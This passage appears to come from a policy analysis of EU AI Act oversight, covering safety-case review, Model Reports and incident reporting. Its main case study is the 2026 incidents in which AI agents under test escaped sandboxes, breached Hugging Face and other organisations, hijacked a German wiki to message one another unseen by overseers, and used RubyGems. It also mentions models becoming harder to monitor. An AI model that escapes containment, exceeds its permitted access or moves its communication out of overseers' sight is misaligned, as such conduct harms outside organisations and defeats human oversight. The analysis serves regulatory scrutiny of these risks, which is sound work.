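The argument helped the reviewers less when they turned to the evidence, because reading an argument more closely can't strengthen the evidence behind it. Two of them examined how strongly each result supported the claim by asking how much more likely the result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a harmless model would almost certainly score 30% or less on the invented provider's test, but a dangerous one would do so half the time. Then such a score favours "harmless" by only two to one. The reviewers didn't publish numbers like these because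 the estimates were too subjective. They judged that the stealth results moderately supported a claim about DeepMind's own tasks but only weakly supported one about real use.

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about 80 working days in total. That is more than the 60 assumed earlier for rerunning an evaluation suite. If the AI Office reviewed one argument this thoroughly for each of 26 new models a year, it would need about 10 officials. If it reviewed one for each of the four compulsory risks, it would need about 40, which is the whole unit.

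Routine reviews should be faster than this one, because some of the reviewers were new to safety cases and had to work out much of what DeepMind hadn't published. Barrett and colleagues write that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing information. Finding the first serious flaw in an argument may therefore be quick, even though showing that none remain takes a lot of work. An official who only wants to know whether to ask the provider more questions can stop at the first serious flaw.

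### When the argument arrives before the evidence

The Code calls for both the argument and the evidence, but if a provider submits an interim report first, officials could have a conclusion for three weeks without any test results to check it against.

Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to work out for themselves how a system might cause harm before they read the developer's analysis, so that the analysis doesn't narrow their thinking. But officials reading an interim report have almost nothing except the developer's conclusion.

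They can still use the time before the results arrive to write down what would support each premise and what would count against it. In the invented provider's case, they might decide that eight refusals, enough to lift the score to the tier, would reopen the question. Setting that limit in advance would make it harder for them to talk themselves into accepting weaker evidence later.

The justification in the interim report also commits the provider to claims that officials can compare with the full report. The provider must finish its full risk assessment before placing the model on the market, so it should already have the results when it writes the interim report. If the justification contains no figures, officials can ask for them immediately. If the safety margin is 20 points in the interim report and 10 in the full one, they can ask what changed.

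The Code requires a changelog when a provider updates a Model Report but doesn't mention one for the step from interim to full report. Officials should keep both versions and compare them. If a provider's interim justification misrepresented its results, the Office could conclude that the provider wasn't acting in good faith and refuse it extra time to submit the full report for its next model.

### Whether full safety cases would help

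A justification under Measure 7.2 already resembles a safety case, but the Code doesn't prescribe its structure. In a full safety case, the provider would break its conclusion into smaller claims and link each to evidence. It would also describe the system and its surroundings, including who can access the model and who oversees it. Reviewers could attach their doubts, which engineers call defeaters, to the exact claims they concern.

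Barrett and colleagues write that even a limited outside review can find problems that change what a safety conclusion means and how well it holds up. They considered DeepMind's safety case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing AI models, which made it easier to criticise. A provider that writes "our testing was thorough and the risk is acceptable" gives a reviewer much less to criticise.

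People who write a safety case tend to favour its conclusion, though. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write one without confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports a search of two decades of literature that often turned up partial safety arguments with no mention of any weakness. Providers under the Code face the same temptation, because they write the justification for a model they have already decided to release. Barrett and colleagues countered this bias by trying to show that the system was unsafe, and officials could do the same.

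Making the argument more formal wouldn't necessarily help. Some computer scientists want to write safety arguments in formal logic so that software can check them. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* surveyed 20 papers about such proposals and found that few explicitly claimed a benefit and none gave substantial evidence of one. It also warned that fewer people can read formal logic than ordinary prose.

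His example of a typical safety argument is that engineers looked for hazards properly and dealt with every hazard they found, so they have dealt with all the hazards. An accident caused by a hazard nobody had thought of would refute the conclusion. Changing the first premise to "engineers found every hazard" makes the argument valid, but nobody can prove that premise. Software could confirm that the argument was valid even if the premise was false. A provider's claim to have identified all the systemic risks of its model is the same kind of premise.

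The quality of the evidence also limits what a safety case can do. Barrett and colleagues argue that testing a model's behaviour from the outside can't provide enough assurance on its own for a decision with such high stakes. In aviation and nuclear power, regulators also expect evidence about how the company works, and a safety case without it would leave a large gap. Companies may also produce long documents to satisfy the regulator without understanding the risks any better. Safety cases in air traffic control can run to more than 500 pages, and nobody at the AI Office has time to read 26 of those a year. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues describe the review of safety arguments as manual, often labour-intensive and dependent on expensive expertise.

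The AI Office would probably gain more from a one-page list of claims, each linked to the records that support it. For the invented provider's cyber tests, the list might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model solves fewer than half of the tasks | Scores and run numbers for all 40 attempts | A rescoring or rerun with 20 or more successes |
| The tasks resemble attacks that could do large-scale harm | A comparison with known attacks | A known attack that requires a skill none of the tasks test |
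| The provider brought out the model's full ability | Time limits, tools and number of attempts for each task | Much better results in longer runs |
| A margin of 20 points covers the remaining error | Differences between the provider's past results and later outside tests | An outside test that scores the model more than 20 points higher |

An official could read this in five minutes and then choose which records to request, starting with any claim for which the provider left the last column blank.

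The Office might be able to ask for such a list without revising the Code. According to the Code's recitals, signatories must interpret the Safety and Security chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act, so the Office could describe the list in guidance as a way of giving the "detailed justification" that Measure 7.2 requires. A provider could object that guidance can explain a duty but not add a new form. It would have little reason to, though, since a provider that has done the work Measure 7.2 requires should be able to complete the list in an afternoon.

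## The testing incidents of 2026 as a hard case

In July 2026, shortly before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. These incidents are a hard case for the Model Report because a provider must submit one only when it places a model on the market, and OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible for the most serious incident.

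### The incidents

Models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) covered OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion the week before, but did not yet know which model was responsible.

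According to Help Net Security, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations because a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet.

Two earlier incidents at OpenAI became public in September, after outside researchers found them. In the spring, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another. They wrote roughly 18,000 posts, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. In May, the company's agents also used RubyGems, an online software registry. The researchers say the agents tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI says it couldn't confirm that, and that the agents only did harmless tasks and collected public information.

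RubyGems stopped signing up new users for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 malicious files. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* reported this without attributing the files to OpenAI's agents. It also mentioned similar cases at Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

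### What the Commission did

On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission of the incidents before making them public. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally". The Reuters report, carried by the Indian Express, doesn't name the officials, but they were speaking for the Commission at a press briefing, so their statements are better evidence than an anonymous leak.

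Less than four weeks later, the Commission sent its first binding requests for information. The news service MLex counted more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Borak's article appeared on 26 August, so Mondaq's date of 29 August for the first requests is either wrong or refers to later ones. According to Soares, the Commission asked how providers protect their models from security threats, allow independent external testing and monitor models after release. It also pressed companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

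The requests came after the hacking incidents but weren't only about them. They went to more than 30 recipients, at least twice the 5 to 15 providers that the Code's drafters expected to face the systemic-risk rules. The question about monitoring after release couldn't reveal much about a model still in the laboratory, because the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines post-market monitoring as starting when the provider places the model on the market.

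In September, attention turned to whether OpenAI had filed the incident reports it owed. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had submitted one on the German wiki but wouldn't say when, according to TNW, relying on Reuters. He warned that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company intends to take.

Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported instead that OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but not the wiki, to the AI Office. Both accounts seem to go back to the same Commission warning in early September, so one outlet may have misunderstood it. Regnier's confirmation is more specific and comes from a named official. A Commission spokesperson also confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems.

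In the autumn, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Uuk summarised them on 24 November from an article in the news outlet Rapporteur, which cited a Commission spokesperson. The Commission wanted to know:

- how many incidents had happened;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response;
- what lay behind reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

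It isn't clear whether the Commission's requests were formal ones under Article 91, which carry fines for false or incomplete answers. OpenAI had already published evidence of reduced monitorability for Astra, which Astra's Model Report should also have covered. The Commission may therefore have wanted more detail than the reports contained, or to check whether other models had the same problem.

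Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU in mid-October as "investigating" the two companies. That word can mean anything from asking a few questions to opening formal proceedings. In their open letter in November, The Future Society and others were still urging the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations and fines, which suggests the Commission had not yet gone that far.

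The evidence for these events is uneven:

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Both companies informed the Commission before the public | Unnamed Commission officials at a press briefing |
| OpenAI filed an incident report on the wiki | Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier; Euractiv disagrees |
| OpenAI filed no incident report on RubyGems | A Commission spokesperson, to Euractiv |
| OpenAI filed an incident report on Hugging Face | Euractiv's own reporting |
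| The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions | A Commission spokesperson, to Rapporteur |
| OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before saying so | Reuters' reporting, without confirmation from the Commission |

### Whether the AI Act covers a model under test

The Commission told Soares that providers' duties cover a model's "entire lifecycle", from the large pre-training run until the provider retires the model. A spokesperson also rejected calls for new safeguards, saying the EU already had "everything in place".

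cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from a German think tank, took the opposite view in August. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, so in cep's view the incident probably fell outside the duty to report. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model supports this reading, since it leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Article 2(8) does keep testing in real-world conditions within the Act, but the Act uses that term for deliberate trials of an AI system in its intended setting, which hardly describes an escape from a sandbox.

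Both sides may be right about a model that the company later puts on the market, because the provider then has to account for the risks from the model's whole development, including tests that went wrong. They would still disagree about a model that never reaches the market. If OpenAI never releases the internal research model, cep's reading would mean that OpenAI never had any duties for it, however much damage the model did.

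The Commission has a good reply in Article 55, which covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Code also requires signatories to assess risks and track serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle. But the Code can't settle the dispute, because its glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and where the Act defines a term, the Act's definition prevails.

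Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts haven't agreed how far the AI Office's powers reach while a provider is still testing a model. He describes the AI Act as "product legislation", which depends on concepts such as placing something on the market. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the systemic-risk rules better, while cep's is closer to the wording of the exemption. A company facing a large fine would have a strong reason to let a court decide between them.

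For now, the AI Office can avoid much of this dispute. European Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of the models involved in the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. OpenAI already had duties to secure that model and report serious incidents, so the AI Office could ask what it did in the test. A complete answer would have to describe at least part of what the other model did. But to fine OpenAI for failing to assess the unreleased model, the Commission would need its broad reading to survive in court.

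Market restrictions would also do little. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can claim to have fixed the problem, or shut down one model and use another. He suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, perhaps including limits on internet access until a company has solved its safety problems. Such limits would have been directly relevant to Anthropic's test environments.

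### What a Model Report could have shown

OpenAI should have sent the AI Office a Model Report on GPT-5.6 Sol, but it wasn't yet required to send one for the unreleased model. A careful official could have found some signs of trouble in the Sol report.

Measure 7.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires the provider to describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee and evaluate other models. The glossary counts a company's own use of its model as use. If OpenAI was running Sol as an agent in its own security tests, that belonged in the report, and an official could have asked how OpenAI kept those agents contained. But a vague phrase such as "we use Sol in internal research" might satisfy the Measure without prompting that question.

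Measure 7.3 requires a high-level description of how the provider intends to develop the model over the next six months, and how its more advanced models may differ in what they can do and tend to do. This is the part of the report most likely to mention an unreleased model. The AI Office could have learned from it that a stronger model was coming, but not necessarily that the model was already running in tests. The Code also allows for such plans to change.

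The same Measure requires the provider to describe its safety mitigations and their limitations, so the provider could have disclosed a weak sandbox there, but it could also have left it out without any obvious breach. Measure 5.1 gives eight examples of safety mitigations, such as filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and none of them is a sandbox for internal tests. The security measures in Commitment 6 are meant to prevent theft of the model and unauthorised access or release. A sandbox that keeps a model away from other people's systems doesn't clearly belong under either heading. The list in Measure 5.1 is open, so the AI Office could say in guidance that it expects providers to describe how they contain models during tests.

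Officials might have learned most from the evaluation results. The Code's list of tendencies that could be a source of systemic risk includes "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to legal duties, and collusion with other AI models, which is relevant to agents that pass messages through a wiki. If OpenAI had tested Sol for either tendency, the results belonged in its Model Report. The UK's AI Security Institute later saw Astra go outside the exercise in a test of this kind. A provider whose tests never allow the model to leave the exercise will have no such result to report.

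No Model Report could have shown the misconfiguration at Anthropic. Anthropic could in good faith have described its test environments as isolated, and an official would have had no reason to doubt it. The error would have been visible in the network settings or the activity logs, and perhaps in transcripts of runs where a model reached a real system. If such runs were rare, five random transcripts would probably not have included one, and Anthropic could have sent the relevant transcripts separately only if someone at the company had noticed the runs.

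### When a provider must update its report

A provider must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. Measure 7.6 gives five examples of such grounds:

- one of the conditions under which the justification would fail has come true;
- the model's abilities or tendencies have changed materially, or will do so, for example through further training or access to new tools;
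- the way people use the model, or build it into AI systems, has changed materially or will do so;
- serious incidents or near misses have involved the model or a similar model;
- developments such as better testing methods suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate.

A near miss is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A similar model is one that the signatory assumes to have materially similar capabilities and tendencies, based on the information it has. Similar models can include other developers' models and models without systemic risk.

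This wording matters for the unreleased model because, if that model was similar to GPT-5.6 Sol, the Hugging Face breach gave OpenAI grounds to update Sol's report even if Sol had played no part in it. The breach might also oblige other companies to update their reports. For example, if Google had reason to think that one of its models was similar to Sol, it would have to consider whether its own justification still held.

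A provider could object that the incident didn't undermine its justification. OpenAI, for example, might argue that customers can't give Sol the access it had in the test. That could be right, but the AI Office can ask for the argument in writing and examine it. The bigger weakness is that the Code sets no fixed deadline for finishing such an update, so officials could wait weeks while the company investigates.

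The Framework may be more useful than the Model Report here, because it covers the models a company is developing as well as those it sells. Under Measure 1.3, a company must reassess its Framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework's adequacy has been materially undermined. The Code's examples of such grounds include incidents and near misses likely to show that the risks of one of the company's models are unacceptable. The assessment must list any instances in which the company failed to follow its Framework, and the reasons. If the assessment leads to a new version of the Framework, the company must send it to the AI Office with a changelog. After July, officials could check whether each company had sent a new version and, if not, ask why.

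A provider must also consider information about incidents and near misses when it identifies the risks of its next model. OpenAI released Astra less than two months after the Hugging Face breach. An official can check in minutes whether Astra's Model Report discusses the breach and the wiki. The RubyGems incident is a less certain test, because OpenAI publicly confirmed it only after Astra's release and may not have known about it earlier.

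### Incident reports

Incident reporting under Commitment 9 doesn't wait for a release. Signatories promise to track, document and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". Their first report is due within a fixed time after they become aware that their model was involved, or suspect it with reasonable likelihood:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
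- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyber-attacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights.

The first report must cover the dates, the victims, the harm, the model, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement and the company's response. It doesn't have to include the root cause, which is probably what officials would most like to know. The company must report that as information becomes available, in updates at least every four weeks, and at the latest in a final report 60 days after the incident is resolved. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures, so the company partly controls when the 60 days begin.

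Whether OpenAI missed a reporting deadline over the RubyGems incident depends largely on the meaning of "serious". The researchers published their findings on 11 September. If OpenAI first learned of the incident then, and it was a serious breach, the first report was due by 16 September. On 18 September, Euractiv published the Commission's confirmation that it had received no formal report. OpenAI could argue that harmless tasks on a public website aren't a serious breach. Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be, and suspects that OpenAI interprets the duty narrowly.

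The wiki incident is even harder to classify. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that it fits neither the category for security breaches nor the one for serious harm. According to Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026), OpenAI said that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. OpenAI published its own framework in mid-September, along with further cases.

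The Code offers a slower way to deal with such cases. If the wiki episode could have led to a serious incident, it was a near miss, and OpenAI should have considered whether to update its Model Report. A provider may also have to include near misses in an incident report, as part of any patterns connected to a serious incident. But the provider judges whether an episode could have led to a serious incident, and the Code sets no deadline for reporting a near miss on its own.

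Reporting also fails if nobody notices the incident. According to TNW, none of the monitoring in place caught the wiki breakout. Measure 9.1 helps a little by requiring signatories to look for incidents in media reports, social media posts and research papers, but a company may still not learn of incidents that outsiders haven't found.

One advantage of incident reports over evaluation results is that someone outside the company often has records too. Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently and later reconstructed what the agents had done. The AI Office can compare such records with the provider's account. Article 91 covers only providers, so an outside organisation would have to share its records voluntarily, but a victim usually has good reason to. Without such records, officials depend on the company that caused the incident. The European Digital SME Alliance notes that almost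 everything publicly known about the Hugging Face breach comes from the company that caused it.

### What the incidents say about the reporting system

A sceptic could take these incidents as proof that Model Reports miss what matters. The most important model didn't yet have a report, and Anthropic's misconfiguration couldn't have appeared in one. Outside researchers, not the AI Office, found the wiki and RubyGems cases. Months after the first disclosures, the Commission still had to ask how many incidents there had been. The AI Office could have counted them itself if the companies had reported every case, but the Code requires them to report only serious incidents.

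A defender could answer that the Commission was able to act only because of the reporting system. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the July incidents before they told the public, and it could send binding questions within weeks of gaining its powers. Several of those questions correspond to existing duties, and a company that must assess external testing, security and changes in risk can't easily reply that it has never considered them. The later question about changes in risk assessment covers much of what an update under Measure 7.6 should contain.

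The defender's case is weaker on the early warnings. Financial Express describes the companies' briefings as voluntary, and with a public disclosure only days away, the companies might have spoken to the Commission even without the law. The law may have contributed, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much.

The sceptic is right about detection, since neither the reports nor the AI Office's powers would have stopped these incidents or revealed them much earlier. The defender has a better case on what happened afterwards, if the Commission uses the answers to its information requests. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, told Soares that the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks the political backing, resources and expertise. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said the requests were a necessary first step but wouldn't be enough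 on their own.

The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were. Officials need little expertise to compare the answers with the incident reports they received and the updates to each company's Framework and Model Reports. For every incident that appears only in a company's answer, they can then ask why the company didn't report it and whether it considered the incident a near miss.
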